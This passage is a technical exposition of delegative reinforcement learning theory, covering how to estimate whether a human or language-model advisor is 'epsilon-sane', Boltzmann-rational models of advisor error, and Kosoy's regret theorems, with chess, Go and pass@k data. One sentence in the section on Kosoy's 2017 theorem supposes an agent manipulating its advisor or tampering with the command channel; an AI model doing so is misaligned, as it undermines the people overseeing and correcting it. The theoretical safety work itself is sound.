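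Guessing too high a probability is dangerous. Suppose b is harmless and the advisor takes it 1% of the time, but the designer has written 10% into H1. The agent will still drop H1 after 44 delegations without seeing b. The chance of 44 such delegations in a row is 0.99⁴⁴, or about 64%, whereas it would be under 1% if the designer's figure were right. In those runs the agent drops the hypothesis that is right about the world and earns 0.5 a round forever instead of 1.

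Guessing too low does much less harm. Suppose the designer writes 1% and the truth is 10%. If b is harmless, the agent will still see it after about ten delegations. If b is a trap, the agent will make 458 delegations instead of 44 before it gives up on b. This wastes the advisor's time, but the agent still ends up with the right policy. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose from the low end of the plausible range.

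### Who can judge whether an action was good

Estimating ε requires someone to judge which actions are optimal or nearly optimal. A judge who is no better than the advisor may make the same mistakes, and may also reject good actions that look strange.

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place. A panel of these commentators judging an advisor who played the same move would have counted it as an error.

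According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* web page, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance. The professional Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, explains that this is AlphaGo's own estimate of the probability that a human player would choose it. He also says there that no experienced human would ever have played it. These two statements have different consequences for Kosoy's agent. If this were the only good move, an advisor who played it with probability 0.0001 would meet the support condition for a tiny ε, while one who never played it would fail the condition.

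But move 37 may not have been the only good move. The support condition concerns the good action the advisor is most likely to take, and a player who would never find move 37 might still have found another nearly as strong. So we can't conclude from the figure that ε was 0.0001 in that position. The figure is also a neural network's prediction, and nobody can check it by counting how often players choose the move, because the position arose only once. Google DeepMind gives the same odds for the 78th move of the fourth game, which Lee did play. His playing it doesn't confirm the estimate either, since people remember the move because it was so surprising.

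Chess moves can be judged more reliably. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used tablebases, which list the outcome under perfect play for every position with at most six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. For positions with more pieces, researchers have to use chess engines, which are much stronger than any human but not perfect. Anderson and colleagues point out that an engine may prefer one of two moves that lead to the same result.

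This can make an advisor look worse than they are. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared two strong engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, and found that their strongest tested versions chose the same move in only 47% of positions. Someone who used one engine to judge the other would conclude that it picks the best move less than half the time. The designer should instead accept every move the reference rates as close to the best, then look at the probability of the most likely one, because Kosoy's condition requires a single optimal action with probability above ε. Five good moves with a probability of 2% each give an ε of just under 0.02, not 0.1.

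### How many observations it takes

Once there is a judge, the designer can estimate ε as follows:

1. List the states that the agent might hand over.
2. In each state, have the reference mark the optimal and nearly optimal actions.
3. Observe the advisor in that state on many separate occasions and count how often they take each marked action.
4. Work out a lower confidence limit for the likeliest marked action, and use the smallest limit over all states.

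If the advisor takes the good action with probability ε, the chance of never seeing it in n observations is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1 this falls below 5% after 29 observations, so 29 observations without the good action are enough to reject ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence. Rejecting 0.01 takes 299 observations, and rejecting 0.0001 takes about 30,000. The number needed is approximately 3/ε. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation in reverse for language models. After 8,192 attempts without a success, the probability of success is below about 0.00037 with 95% confidence.

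No number of observations without a sighting can show that the probability is exactly zero. A single sighting proves that it is above zero but gives little information about its size. One sighting in 29 observations suggests a probability of about 3%, yet the lower 95% confidence limit is only 0.18%. To show with the same confidence that the probability is above 10%, the designer would need at least ten sightings in 50 observations.

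The task is harder when there are many states. Suppose the good action has a probability of 0.1 in each of 1,000 states. After 29 observations per state, the designer should expect about 47 states where the good action has never appeared, just by chance. To reduce the risk of any such false alarm to 5%, the designer needs 94 observations per state, or 94,000 in total.

These formulas also assume that each observation is an independent draw from the same probabilities. A person who faces the same question 29 times in an afternoon will remember the previous answer, so the draws aren't independent. Asking 29 different people doesn't solve the problem. If 10% of them take the good action, each person might take it 10% of the time, or one in ten might always take it while the others never do. In the second case, most of the individual advisors have no support for the good action.

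Finally, the state has to include everything that affects the advisor's choice. Anderson and colleagues found that the blunder rate of online players rises sharply when they have less than about ten seconds left. An estimate of ε from calm conditions therefore doesn't apply to an emergency, even if the board position is the same.

### Why a good average is not enough

Chess players choose the engine's top-ranked move quite often. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used games from the website Lichess, where the average rating is about 1500 and stronger players have higher ratings. Players rated 1900 chose the same move as Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep, in 41.1% of positions, and players rated 1100 did so about five percentage points less often. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports similar figures of 36.9% for players rated up to 1600, 39.8% for those between 1600 and 2000, and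 44.6% for those above 2000.

Kosoy's theorem needs the probability that the advisor chooses the best move in the worst state the agent can reach, which these averages don't give. An average of 37% could come from a player who chooses the best move every time in 37% of positions and never in the rest. If the averages applied to every position, even a weak player would be an excellent source of examples, with an ε above 0.3.

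Some positions are much harder than others. Anderson and colleagues measured the danger of a position by the share of legal moves that are blunders. A simple model fits their results well: players are c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, where c is about 15 for amateurs and about 100 for tournament players. According to this model, amateurs blunder about 3% of the time when three in ten moves are blunders, but about 38% of the time when nine in ten are. Even players rated 2700 blundered more often in the most dangerous positions than players rated 1200 did in fairly safe ones.

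Choosing a stronger advisor doesn't always help either. Some endgame positions occurred thousands of times in the data, so Anderson and colleagues could compare players of different strengths in the same position. In several of the most common positions, stronger players blundered more often, which a designer who judged advisors by their ratings alone would miss.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, looked for positions in which skill makes a large difference. They used Maia-2, a neural network that Tang and colleagues trained to predict the moves of human players at a given rating. From more than a million positions where the prediction changes from a blunder to the best move as the rating rises, they obtained these figures:

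| Rating given to Maia-2 | Positions in which its top prediction is the best move |
|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% |

The percentages are based on predicted moves, not moves that players made, and the researchers selected the positions to show a contrast. They also aren't values of ε, since a player may sometimes play a move other than Maia-2's top prediction. But they show that a moderate difference in average skill can hide large differences in particular positions. For players rated below 1200, the predicted move is usually wrong in these positions, although weak players agree with Stockfish more than a third of the time overall.

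A fitted model of this kind may be the only way to estimate ε in states that the advisor has met once or never, because it pools evidence from similar states and assigns a probability to every action. Such models are improving. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves correctly, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test. But this score depends only on the move ranked most likely, so a model could score well and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about a move with a probability of 0.0001. A designer should therefore test the model's small probabilities separately, for example by checking that people play about one in a hundred of the moves to which it assigns about 1%. Networks like these also normally give every available option some positive probability, so they cannot be used to show that an advisor would never take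 an action.

### What repeated sampling shows about language models

No person will answer the same question thousands of times, but a language model will, and each answer can be an independent draw. Researchers often report *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the following figures for the model Qwen3-14B-Base on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics:

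| Answers per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct answer | 12.0% | 22.8% | 33.2% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 76.7% |

The model appears unable to solve most of the problems when it answers each one once, but 1,024 answers to each show that it can. It would still fail as an advisor for any practical ε. The model didn't solve seven of the problems in 1,024 attempts at each, which puts the probability of a correct answer below about 0.003 for each of them.

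Some of the successes may also be lucky guesses. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, a model found a correct answer to every problem within 8,192 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise warns against equating pass rates at large k with support. A lucky guess counts as a correct action if the judge only cares about the number, but not if the agent is supposed to learn a method from it.

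Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure, *Cover@τ*, that comes very close to the support condition. It is the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least τ. They imagine two models that both average 50%. One solves every problem half the time, and the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. As advisors, the first would meet the support condition for any ε below 0.5, and the second wouldn't meet it for any ε. In Kosoy's terms, Cover@τ has to be 100% at some τ above ε.

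Real models are usually far from that. On five kinds of problems that differed from the training examples, the base model that Dragoi and colleagues tested solved 14.9% of the problems with probability at least 0.2, and only 1.1% with probability at least 0.8. Wu and colleagues found that a small model solved only 34.5% of the problems in a task called boxnet, even with 16,384 attempts at each. For each unsolved problem, the probability of success per attempt is probably below 0.0002.

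Extra training can improve an advisor's average performance but make it a worse advisor for Kosoy's purposes. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a task of counting animals' legs, training raised the success rate for single answers from 4% to 28%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 40% of the problems and the trained one only 30%. Across all the tasks, one trained model solved 36 problems that its predecessor had never solved, but never solved 163 that its predecessor had solved at least once.

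Training doesn't always have this effect. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. The gap between the two versions was still narrowing at 256 attempts, so the original model might have caught up more with further attempts. But a success that takes thousands of attempts is of little use in an advisor. A designer choosing between two models should compare how many problems each solves with probability at least ε, the lowest success probability the agent can tolerate, rather than the average or the pass rate at very large k.

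### Coverage in offline reinforcement learning

A similar quantity, the *coverage coefficient* or concentrability coefficient, appears in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't act or ask questions. In its simplest form, it is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, between how often a target policy would take that action in that state and how often the combination appears in the data. If the target policy does something that never appears in the records, the coefficient is infinite and the usual guarantees fail.

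Suppose the records come from an ε-sane advisor, and the target policy always takes the optimal action that this advisor takes with probability above ε. In any state, the target policy is less than 1/ε times as likely as the advisor to take that action, so 1/ε serves as a coverage coefficient for single decisions.

The full coefficient can be much larger, because it also depends on how often the advisor reaches each state. Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row, the advisor takes each with probability 0.1, and any other action leads back to the start. Only one attempt in ten billion will contain the whole sequence, so a set of records is very unlikely to show how the task ends. Kosoy's agent can choose where to delegate, so the advisor only has to cover each state separately, rather than whole sequences. Once the agent has seen the first correct action and knows that it is safe,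 it can take that action itself and delegate in the next state. At about ten delegations per step, it needs roughly 100 to see the whole sequence.

Long sequences are again a problem when a language model's whole response counts as a single action. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) treats responses this way. It defines coverage as the probability that a model gives to high-quality responses, and shows that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for methods such as best-of-N, which generate many responses and keep the best one, to work. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will produce a fully correct response about once in a thousand attempts. If the agent can query the model one step at a time, and the reference can evaluate single steps, the same model has an ε of nearly 0.5 instead of 0.001.

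## Modelling the advisor as Boltzmann-rational

Counting an advisor's choices in each state soon takes more observations than any person will provide, so designers usually assume a formula for how people choose and fit it to the available data. The most common formula treats the advisor as *Boltzmann-rational*, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. An advisor who fits this formula meets the support condition easily, because the best action is always the most likely. But the formula also gives every other action, including fatal ones, a nonzero probability.

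### The formula

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The probability that the advisor takes a is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best one. Only differences in value matter. An action worth d less than another is e^(−βd) times as likely.

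Suppose a cleaning robot at the top of the stairs has three actions. It can clean and earn 1, wait and earn 0, or drive off the stairs and earn 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, a round's reward is worth 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, so waiting for one round and cleaning from then on has a value of 0.9. An owner who chooses for the robot would do so with these probabilities:

| Action | Value | Probability with β = 5 | Probability with β = 20 |
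|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 62.0% | 88.1% |
| Wait | 0.9 | 37.6% | 11.9% |
| Drive off the stairs | 0 | 0.42%, or 1 in 239 | 1 in 550 million |

Raising β from 5 to 20 increases the probability of the best action by less than 50%, but it reduces the probability of the fall by a factor of more than two million. The formula is much more sensitive to large losses than to small ones.

The value of β depends on the units of reward. Pitis points out that choices determine only the product of β and the reward scale, so someone with β = 1 for rewards in cents has β = 100 for the same rewards in dollars. Kosoy's reward scale from 0 to 1 fixes the units, but a β from another study can't be carried over to it directly.

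### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the underlying principle, the *choice axiom*, in 1959. It requires the relative probability of choosing two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Someone who chooses tea twice as often as coffee should still do so when milk is also available.

The exponential follows if this ratio depends only on the difference in value, d, so that it can be written ψ(d). The ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the difference in value between A and B, and d₂ is the difference between B and C. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β. This step needs at least three options because it multiplies the ratios for two different pairs.

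An older idea leads to the same formula. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone described a person who perceives each option's value with random error and picks the option that seems best. Thurstone tentatively assumed that the errors were normally distributed. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley later found that double exponential errors make the model agree exactly with Luce's axiom. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for each option, no other distribution does this once people choose among three options as well as two. Yellott also derived the double exponential from a requirement weaker than Luce's axiom. If a tray holds one cup each of coffee, tea and milk, replacing each cup with five identical ones shouldn't change how often people choose coffee.

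The third derivation assumes we know only that someone's choices achieve a certain average value, somewhat below the best possible. Many sets of probabilities would give that average. The *maximum-entropy* principle selects the most random of them, on the grounds that it adds no other assumptions. To find it, we maximise −Σ p ln p while holding Σ p and Σ pQ fixed. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives ln p = βQ + a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula, where β is the multiplier that enforces the required average. β is larger when the average is closer to the best value. In the example, β = 5 corresponds to an average value of 0.958. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) presents the model this way.

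None of these arguments is evidence about how people behave at a staircase. Pitis offers the axioms as rules for what an artificial agent should do, and explicitly contrasts this with Luce's aim of describing people. Yellott stipulates that choice probabilities are never 0 or 1. The positive probability of a trap therefore comes from mathematical assumptions that ordinary choices hardly test.

Rival models can fit those choices almost equally well and still disagree about how likely a trap is. Thurstone's normal errors and double exponential errors can give probabilities within one percentage point of each other for every pair of options. But when the model with double exponential errors gives a trap a probability of 1 in 22,000, the matching model with normal errors gives it about 1 in 500 million. Pitis also discusses *sparsemax*, a relative of the Boltzmann formula that uses a different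 measure of randomness and can give poor actions zero probability. With β = 5 in the robot example, it gives 62.5% for cleaning, 37.5% for waiting and exactly zero for the stairs. An observer could not realistically tell this owner from the Boltzmann-rational one without seeing a fall, but only the sparsemax owner is safe in this state.

### One slip can make a trap look safe

A Boltzmann-rational advisor easily meets the support half of ε-sanity if it plans as far ahead as the agent. It takes the best action at least as often as any other, so with A actions it takes the best one with probability at least 1/A. With three actions, the condition holds for any ε below 1/3, even if β is zero. Raising ε above 1/3 would hardly improve Kosoy's regret bound.

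The number of actions does affect the advisor's choice probabilities, and it depends partly on how the designer divides the actions up. Pitis gives the example of a language model with eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The formula gives the ten paraphrases 91% of the probability and the one different response 9%. Similarly, if a designer lists ten slightly different angles at which the robot can drive off the stairs, the owner with β = 5 drives it off 4.0% of the time instead of 0.42%, even though β is unchanged. The usual remedy, *nested logit*, groups similar actions, so that the advisor in effect chooses a group first and then an action within it.

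A Boltzmann-rational advisor takes every available action with positive probability, because an exponential is never zero. The safety half of the support condition therefore fails in every state where an unsafe action is available. The 2019 algorithm's behaviour then depends on which hypotheses the designer has listed.

If every hypothesis contains a Boltzmann-rational advisor, every action passes the agent's check, so the agent never delegates and may drive off the stairs as soon as it draws a wrong hypothesis.

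Suppose instead that the designer lists only ε-sane advisors, as the theorem requires, but the real owner sometimes takes an unsafe action. Every hypothesis in which that action is unsafe assigns zero probability to the advisor taking it. A single observation of the owner taking the action therefore refutes all of these hypotheses, including the true one, and leaves only hypotheses in which the action is safe. The discard threshold does not prevent this, because multiplying by zero removes a hypothesis no matter how much evidence the agent had for it.

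The agent's false conclusion that an action is safe matters mainly when the advisor's slip doesn't destroy the robot at once. Suppose the robot falls on one in ten trips along a shortcut at the edge of the stairs. The owner avoids the shortcut but presses the wrong button once, and the robot gets across. The agent now considers the shortcut safe and will keep using it if it saves time, which gives the robot a 65% chance of falling within the next ten trips.

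This can happen even when slips are rare. With a slip rate of 0.1% and 200 delegations, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. With 1,000 delegations it is 63%. Keeping the chance below 1% over 200 delegations requires a slip rate of at most about 1 in 20,000 choices.

Under the Boltzmann formula, that improvement requires a surprisingly small increase in β. If cleaning and waiting are almost equally good and falling loses everything, a slip rate of 0.1% corresponds to β = 6.2 and one of 1 in 20,000 to β = 9.2. Partial traps are harder to rule out. Snapping off one of the robot's two brushes only halves its value, and if this replaced falling as the third option, an owner with β = 9.2 would choose it about 0.5% of the time. The chance of it happening at least once in 200 delegations would be 63%.

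### A theorem for advisors who slip

Kosoy proved a result for advisors like this in 2017, before the work on ε-sane advisors. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor sees the reward. The agent uses its current beliefs to estimate how much value each action would lose, and delegates if it can't find an action with a small enough expected loss. It doesn't judge an action by whether the advisor might ever take it, so it treats a single mistake by the advisor only as evidence for updating its beliefs.

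The advisor has to be β-rational in a sense that is looser than the Boltzmann formula. Let V(h) be the best value available after history h, and Q(h, a) the best value after taking action a. Kosoy calls a policy *strictly β-rational* if, for every history and every action,

P(a | h) ≤ exp(β × (Q(h, a) − V(h))) × the probability of the likeliest action

The exponent is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so the definition limits how often the advisor makes each mistake. A Boltzmann-rational advisor makes each mistake exactly as often as this limit allows. A perfect advisor satisfies the definition for every β, even if it chooses between tied best actions with equal probability.

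The advisor's most likely action must still be optimal, however. This excludes the random advisor who was ε-sane for slot machines and the owner who waits 49 times out of 50. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* drops this requirement but doesn't allow the advisor any slips, so each theorem covers some advisors that the other excludes.

With planning horizon t, a reward n rounds away has weight e^(−n/t), so t corresponds to 1/(1 − γ). The theorem allows a countably infinite set of hypotheses, and the environments don't have to be Markov decision processes. If the advisor in each hypothesis is β-rational for a β that grows faster than t^(2/3), there is an agent whose regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, approaches zero as t grows, whichever hypothesis is true.

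The definition of β-rationality also covers advisors who can become *corrupt*, for example because the agent manipulates them or tampers with the channel they use to send commands. Before they become corrupt, they must choose as if corruption would make the agent do as badly as possible from then on. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong, since an agent that has already learned a lot might notice the corruption and carry on without the advisor.

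### Why β has to grow

The ceiling limits the expected loss from a delegation. An action that loses d has a probability of at most e^(−βd), so it adds at most d × e^(−βd) to the expected loss. This product peaks at about 0.37/β, when d = 1/β. Much worse actions are so unlikely that they add less. The expected loss per delegation is therefore of order 1/β, even when traps are available.

A comment under the post explains where the power 2/3 comes from. Suppose the agent acts by itself whenever it has an action with an expected loss below t^(−1/x)/β, for some number x that we can choose:

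- Acting alone for about t rounds then costs up to t × t^(−1/x)/β, which is t^(1 − 1/x)/β.
- A loss of t^(−1/x)/β changes the odds of the advisor's choices by only about t^(−1/x). Detecting a difference of size δ takes about 1/δ² observations, so the agent may need t^(2/x) delegations. At a cost of order 1/β each, they add up to t^(2/x)/β.

As x increases, the first term rises and the second falls. They are equal at x = 3, where each is t^(2/3)/β. Their sum shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

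Kosoy illustrates the condition with the three actions of the robot example: driving off the stairs leads into a trap, waiting earns nothing for a round, and cleaning earns 1. Suppose t = 1,000 and β = 100, which is exactly t^(2/3). Driving off the stairs loses everything, so the owner almost never does it; its probability is near e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44). Waiting loses only a thousandth of the total value, so the owner prefers cleaning just slightly. Cleaning is e^0.1 (about 1.1) times as likely as waiting, which means the owner cleans about 52.5% of the time and waits about 47.5% of the time.

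An agent that always delegated to this owner would earn a little over 0.5 a round. Kosoy's agent can earn much more. Suppose it has six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the three effects to three buttons. It delegates for on the order of t^(2/3) rounds, sees which button the owner presses most, and presses that one from then on.

The constant omitted by "of order" is large here. With odds of 52.5 to 47.5, an agent that goes by the majority needs to see about 1,080 choices to be 95% sure of picking the better action, which is more than its whole planning horizon. With t = 1,000,000 and β = 10,000, it needs about 108,000 choices, or 11% of the horizon. The theorem guarantees a good result only in the long run, and reaching it takes a very long time when the advisor's β is near the minimum.

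### Must a soft maximiser eventually fall in?

A reader of the post objected that the theorem seemed impossible. The reader argued that a *soft maximiser*, which chooses actions by a formula like Boltzmann's, takes every action with positive probability, including those that lead into traps. An agent that relies on such an advisor would therefore fall into a trap with positive probability, so its regret would have to be linear.

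Kosoy replied that this is true of an advisor whose policy stays the same as the horizon t grows. If the agent has a fixed probability p of entering a trap, its loss is proportional to p × t. But in the theorem, both the advisor's policy and the agent's depend on t. The probability of entering a trap, p(t), approaches zero as t grows, so the loss p(t) × t grows more slowly than t. The loss from a trap is at most 1 on the normalised scale, so a patient agent can accept a small enough risk of one.

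The reply settles the mathematical question, but it makes the advisor's carefulness depend on how far ahead the agent plans. For an agent to plan ten times as far ahead, the advisor's β must be about 4.6 times as high. In the example, the probability of the trap has to fall from e^(−100) to about e^(−464). A change in the agent's discount factor would not make a person that much more careful.

The theorem also seems to require more than the agent needs. If the agent delegates 1,000 times, a slip rate of one in a million keeps the total risk at 0.1%. The absurdly small numbers come from using one β for both trivial and fatal losses.

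### Whether one β can describe a person

Kosoy observes that t^(2/3) is easy to exceed when only the next reward is at stake. Someone who chooses by a Boltzmann formula with a constant parameter on the next reward has a β proportional to t on the normalised scale, because each round's reward is only about 1/t of the total. For example, an owner who prefers cleaning to waiting by 95 to 5 has a β of about 2,900 when t = 1,000, far above the t^(2/3) value of 100.

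Suppose the same owner drives off the stairs 0.1% of the time. Cleaning is then 950 times as likely as falling, which gives a β of 6.9. No single β fits both habits, since 2,900 would make a fall virtually impossible and 6.9 would make the owner almost indifferent between cleaning and waiting. Kosoy's definition has to hold for every action, so the lower value applies.

Data from chess point the same way. The model that Anderson and colleagues fitted to blunders is the Boltzmann formula with two values. Its ratios are 15 for amateurs and 100 for tournament players, which make β times the loss 2.7 and 4.6. A blunder in an online game matters much less than a surgical accident, so surgeons may well do better, but β times the loss would have to reach 100 to match the example.

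Most people who know they are clumsy would also keep away from the stairs, but the formula leaves out this precaution. Q measures the value of an action followed by perfect behaviour, so standing one step from the stairs is as good as standing across the room. The version that Pitis derives makes this problem slightly worse because it adds a bonus for having a choice. With β = 5, having the option of driving off the stairs raises a state's value by about 0.0008.

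Several researchers have tried to improve the fit by letting β vary. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue that each kind of feedback needs its own β, since showing a robot what to do can be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better. They collected demonstrations and comparisons from seven people, using controls that made demonstrating difficult. Fitting β to each person's demonstrations let the robot infer the reward more accurately than using the default of β = 1. For comparisons, fitting made little difference because people answered nearly perfectly. An advisor who takes over is giving a demonstration, so a designer shouldn't estimate the advisor's β from comparisons.

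Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from simulated experts in small grid worlds, where slightly underestimating an expert's rationality worked better than overestimating it. When the assumed β is too high, the agent treats each choice as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the third button is as good as cleaning, and that otherwise the button sends the robot off the stairs. It then sees the owner choose that button and has no other evidence. If it assumes β = 5, its estimate of the chance that the button is harmless rises to about 8%. If it assumes β = 20, the estimate rises above 99.999%, even though the choice would be an ordinary mistake for an owner whose true β is 5. As the assumed β goes to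 infinity, the agent rules out the harmful possibility entirely, as the 2019 algorithm does.

Lerner proposes making β depend on the state, so that a model can represent someone who is competent in familiar situations and erratic elsewhere. Lerner developed the theory and ran a small test on simulated data, but did not run the planned experiments on people. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β with the likely reliability of each judgement, so that a reward model learns less from doubtful ones.

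The support condition still holds when β varies, since the best action has a probability of at least 1/A wherever β is zero or more. But the variation can severely reduce safety. If cleaning and waiting are again about equally good, an advisor with β = 10 in calm conditions and β = 2 in an emergency drives off the stairs with probability 1 in 44,000 when calm and 6.3% in an emergency. If two of 200 delegations happen in an emergency, the chance of at least one slip is 13%, compared with 0.5% if all 200 happen in calm conditions. An agent that asks when it is unsure may well ask more often in emergencies, so the average β from a quiet training session could be very misleading.

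Time pressure can also threaten the support condition. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) studies a formula that divides each option's utility by a noise level, which depends on the time available to decide, and then adds a fixed bias for that option. When the noise is high, the choice depends almost entirely on the biases. A hurried advisor with a strong bias towards waiting may then take the best action with probability well below 1/A.

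Advisors also get better with practice. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to optimise, not learning or exploration, although it could represent exploration if β grew without limit over time. Such growth does not by itself meet Kosoy's condition, because the theorem needs a higher β for a longer planning horizon from the first round. In the example with six hypotheses, all the delegations come at the beginning, when a novice's β is lowest. A designer with a novice advisor should therefore let the advisor practise before the agent starts delegating.

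### Lapses and repeated choices

Sometimes people press the wrong button without weighing up anything. A *lapse rate* represents this as a fixed probability that the chooser ignores all values and picks an action at random. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, combine lapses with the Boltzmann formula and with a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action. Leaving aside the parts of their model that concern planning, and writing λ for the lapse rate, the probability of an action is

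P(a) = (1 − λ) × (Boltzmann probability with repetition bias) + λ/A

The repetition bias is a number b added to βQ for the action chosen last time. It multiplies the odds of that action by e^b, which is about 20 when b = 3.

They fitted preferences and decision errors together to the choices of three language models in games about sharing money and protecting a common resource. The full model predicted new choices better than simpler versions that left out some of the errors or assumed optimal planning. This makes the approach promising for a designer who wants to use a language model as the advisor, but it doesn't show that people's errors have the same form. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests a related mixture that a robot could assume for people, in which they act out of habit with some probability and otherwise follow a Boltzmann formula whose β may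 vary with the state. The paper gives this only as an example and doesn't fit it to anyone's choices.

Repetition weakens the support condition, but the condition still holds. In the example with t = 1,000 and β = 100, an owner with b = 3 who has just waited cleans only about 5% of the time instead of 52.5%. The most likely action is no longer the best one, so the owner isn't β-rational for any positive β. The owner's choice also depends on the previous action, so the designer has to include that action in the state to use the 2019 theorem.

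With a lapse rate of λ, each of the A actions has a probability of at least λ/A, so the support condition holds for any ε below that, even if the advisor would otherwise never take the best action. For example, with λ = 0.3% and three actions, an owner who always means to wait will still clean by accident once in 1,000 rounds on average.

But the chance of a lapse does not depend on the action's value, so the same owner will also drive the robot off the stairs once in 1,000 rounds. This is the 0.1% slip rate from before, and neither a higher β nor a worse trap will lower it. An agent that delegates until it learns about cleaning has an even chance of seeing the robot fall first.

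The 2017 theorem therefore doesn't cover an owner who lapses either. If the most likely action has a probability of nearly 1 and a total trap has a probability of 0.1%, the owner can't be β-rational for any β above about 6.9, however long the horizon is. But t^(2/3) reaches 6.9 at a horizon of only about 18 rounds, and the owner falls further short of it as the horizon grows.

A designer can look for lapses by checking whether slips become rarer as the stakes rise. If they do, the Boltzmann part of the model explains at least some of them. If the rate levels off at 0.1%, the remaining slips are probably lapses, though it takes about 3,000 observations without a slip to reject a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence. Extra care about values will not remove these slips, but a change to the controls might, such as having the robot ask the owner to confirm each command before carrying it out. If the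 owner overlooks one mistaken command in a hundred, the slip rate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, and the chance of a slip in 200 delegations falls from 18% to 0.2%.

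## Deterministic advisors and fixed habits

An advisor who always takes the best action meets the support condition without randomizing or experimenting. Kosoy requires the advisor to take some optimal action with probability above ε. This advisor takes one with probability 1, which exceeds any ε below 1. An optimal action is also safe, so the advisor is ε-sane.

Such an advisor can also teach the agent quickly. Suppose that under one hypothesis, b is the best action and the advisor always takes it, while under the other, b is a trap and the advisor always takes a. The agent can then learn which hypothesis is true from a single delegation.

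Randomness helps only when the advisor is imperfect, because it can add a better action to the advisor's support. In any given state, a deterministic advisor takes an optimal action either every time or never. One who acts optimally in 99 states out of 100 therefore fails the support condition for every ε, because they never take an optimal action in the remaining state. If that state has four safe actions, a clumsy advisor who picks among them at random gives better examples there than a skilful advisor who always repeats the same suboptimal one.

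Whether an advisor counts as deterministic depends on what the designer includes in the state. Suppose the owner sends the robot into the kitchen only on Saturdays, although the kitchen is dirty every day. If the state leaves out the day of the week, the owner seems to choose the kitchen with probability 1/7, but an agent that delegates 44 times on a Tuesday will never see the owner choose it. If the state includes the day, the owner is deterministic and fails the support condition on six days out of seven.

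### How the agent comes to discard the truth

In the earlier example, action a gives a reward of 0.5. Under H1, action b gives a reward of 1 and the advisor takes it 10% of the time, while under H2, b is a trap that the advisor always avoids. Now suppose b is harmless, but the advisor always takes a out of habit.

Each time the agent delegates, it sees the advisor take a again, which multiplies the odds of H1 by 0.9 as before. With η = 0.01, the agent drops H1 once the odds fall below 1 to 99. This takes 44 delegations, since ln 99/(−ln 0.9) = 43.6. From then on, the agent takes a every round and earns half the reward it could.

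Kosoy's proof limits the chance of dropping the true hypothesis to η(N − 1), which is 1% here, but a true hypothesis has to be right about the advisor as well as the world. H1 is right about b but wrong about the owner, so the list contains no true hypothesis, the limit doesn't apply, and the agent is certain to drop H1 if it runs for long enough.

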